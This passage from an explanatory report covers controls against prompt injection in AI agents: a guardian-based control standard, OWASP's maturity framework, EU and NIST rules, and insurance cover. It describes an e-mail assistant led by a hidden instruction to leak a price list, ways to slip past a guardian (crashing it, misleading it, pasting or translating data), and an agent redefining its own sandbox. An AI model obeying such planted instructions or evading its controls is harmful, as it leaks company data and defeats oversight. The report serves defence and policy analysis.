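A rule about the file would be harder to enforce than this rule about the recipient. The model might paste the price list into the message or translate it, and a check on attachments would miss both. Only a small core of ACS is mandatory, and the layer for tracking where data came from is optional, so a supplier could truthfully say that its product supports ACS even if the product couldn't trace the price list.

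The standard also leaves the guardian's design to whoever builds it. The same hidden passage could also mislead a guardian that is itself a language model. If the guardian crashes, the host should block the message, since otherwise an attacker could get the message through by causing a crash. The agent must also not be able to change the rules. Help Net Security cites a flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI (CVE-2025-59532) in which the agent's own output could redefine the limits of its sandbox.

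Before ACS can work, agent platforms have to add the hooks, someone has to supply a guardian, and each company has to write its rules. The roadmap in a public copy of the Agent Control Standard's code repository schedules a sample guardian for version 1 and support for "deny" and "modify" in MCP itself for version 3. There are no figures yet on how many products use the standard. Microsoft has published a separate Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated to ACS. *Tutorial 55* applies Microsoft's specification to an e-mail tool as well, with "allow", "transform" and "deny" as the outcomes. If some platforms adopt the standard and others adopt Microsoft's specification, companies may still have to write their rules twice.

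### When oversight lags behind the agent

On 3 June 2026, OWASP published an agent maturity framework for companies whose agents have outgrown their controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes its two scales. One has six tiers of deployment, from tools that staff adopt without approval (AT0) through assistants built into a supplier's product (AT1) to agents the company builds itself (AT5). The other has four levels of governance. At level 1, a company runs pilots without defined limits on what the agents may do. At level 2, it has formal policies, a named owner and human approval for high-impact decisions. Level 3 adds continuous monitoring and a way to stop an agent immediately.

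If governance is too weak for the deployment, the company can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until its existing controls are enough. A company at level 1 that has built its own e-mail assistant could take months to reach level 2, but it could switch off automatic sending within a day.

The deployment tier is a poor guide to danger, however, because it mostly describes who built the agent and how. Microsoft 365 Copilot would probably count as AT1, yet EchoLeak could have exposed company data through it. Companies also have to find their agents before they can classify them, and only 37% have a policy for detecting unapproved AI, according to IBM data cited by Help Net Security. Nobody seems to have tested whether companies that use the framework add controls sooner.

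### Standards and legal duties

A legal duty or a customer's contract gives companies a deadline, whereas they can ignore a framework. The main requirements differ considerably in status, and few name a threat catalogue.

| Requirement | Status | Security content | Catalogue named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted on 8 December 2025; national publication due by 30 September 2026 | 13 principles, from design to disposal | ATLAS mitigations, the OWASP AI Exchange and NIST's attack taxonomy, none of them mandatory |
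| NIST control overlays for AI | In development; concept paper in August 2025, first outline in January 2026 | Selected controls for particular uses of AI, including agents | NIST's attack taxonomy |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 | Secure default settings, security updates, reports of exploited flaws | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Original start date 2 August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 | Protection of high-risk systems against attack | None |
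| NIS2 and DORA | National laws for NIS2 due since October 2024; DORA applies since January 2025 | Risk management and rapid incident reports | None |

The European standard builds on ETSI's earlier specification, TS 104 223. According to ETSI (2026), it covers AI systems intended for real-world use, including generative AI. Its principles include evaluating threats, securing the supply chain and keeping up with updates. Publication as a national standard doesn't make it law. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations, so a company probably can't use the standard as automatic proof of compliance with the AI Act.

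NIST's overlays will adapt SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, to AI systems. NIST (2025) proposed separate overlays for several uses, including single agents and groups of agents. In January, NIST (2026) issued an outline for discussion that covers predictive AI. In late August, NIST was still offering that outline and listing the two agent overlays as proposals, so a company with an e-mail assistant had no finished agent overlay to follow.

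The Cyber Resilience Act could shorten the delay most directly, because it will legally require manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings and, where applicable, automatic security updates switched on. Automatic updating is also the remedy here with the best measured effect on adoption lag. In measurements that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent updates reached half of all vulnerable computers two weeks sooner than updates that required user action. The Act doesn't cover assistants that companies build only for their own staff.

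The AI Act's security duty applies to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, but not to an ordinary e-mail assistant. The Commission's proposal would delay the duty until as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. NIS2, which covers organisations in important sectors such as energy and health, requires an early warning within 24 hours. DORA, which covers financial firms, requires them to report a major incident within four hours. But these reporting deadlines don't require anyone to remove the tool an assistant uses to send e-mail before a theft happens.

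### What insurers cover

Insurers can ask for controls without waiting for a law. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 threats, many of them from OWASP and ATLAS, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people judged from public material whether the threat was covered, excluded or left unclear.

| Position | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
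|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | Not counted |

The 52.7% is based on the researchers' reading of marketing pages, not signed policies, and they treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit. The share also depends on which products they chose, and 14 of the 26 were sold specifically to cover AI. So the figure doesn't mean that insurers would pay for about half of AI losses.

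Insurers claimed that eight products covered false statements by a model and that eight covered leaks of sensitive information. Cover was mostly unclear for instructions hidden in tool descriptions and for attacks that run up computing bills. No product covered staff use of unapproved AI, and several exclusions applied to it. Individual insurers differed much more sharply. AIUC, which specialises in insuring AI agents, appeared to cover 44 of the 55 threats, while one exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley ruled out 39.

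The theft of the price list shows how an insurance claim could be disputed. An ordinary cyber policy may cover "unauthorized access to a Computer System", but whether a prompt injection counts is debatable, because the assistant was authorised to open the file and send mail, and the attacker never logged in.

Insurers already use catalogues to decide whom to insure and at what price. AIUC, for example, ties its cover to an audit against its own standard for agents. Leung and colleagues suggest that insurers check whether a client's agent has Willison's three properties before offering cover. An insurer could then require the client to remove one of them by a set date.

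But insurers have little evidence for setting discounts. None of the AI products in the study had a published loss history, and two of the main sellers had offered cover for less than two years. Cover also doesn't closely match recorded incidents. Seven products covered model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes), but a companion study of 3,054 incidents by the same group found none caused by it. Three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

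Insurance also can't make a builder pay for losses that fall on other people. In the earlier example of a €50,000 control, the builder would bear only €20,000 of the losses the control prevents, so the builder's insurer won't offer a discount larger than that. If the law made the builder liable for all €200,000, the insurer could afford a discount larger than the control's cost. The study didn't test whether insured companies adopt controls sooner, so it remains a reasonable guess that they do.

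### Paperwork and old priorities

The main objection to all such requirements is that companies will produce whatever documents an auditor accepts, while the list behind the requirement becomes outdated. Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* makes the first of these complaints about OWASP's framework, which grades a company's governance without regard to who checked the grade.

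Good evidence supports the second complaint. The payment card industry's 2006 security standard listed the ten risks from OWASP's 2004 web list. OWASP replaced that list in 2007, but the card standard caught up only in October 2008. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cites the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, although NIST had published a newer edition nine months before ETSI adopted the standard. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product whose wording had changed to reflect OWASP's March 2026 list for agent skills.

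Careful drafting can prevent some of the delay. In 2010 the card industry added a note that companies must follow current best practice when lists such as OWASP's change. ETSI cites ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange without a date, which under its rules means the latest version. But an edit by an outside organisation could then put a supplier out of compliance overnight. ETSI avoids this by making the references optional, but then an auditor can't insist on them. A contract could instead name the latest edition and give the supplier six months to test whatever is new.

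An old list also does less harm when the requirement limits what an agent can do. A rule that the e-mail assistant may not write to unknown addresses works equally well whether OWASP named the attack in 2023 or nobody has named it yet.

Compliance that exists only on paper is harder to prevent, but auditors can ask for evidence from the running system. They could send the assistant a message with a hidden instruction, worded differently at each audit. They could then check that no data leaves the company and that the refusal appears in the log.
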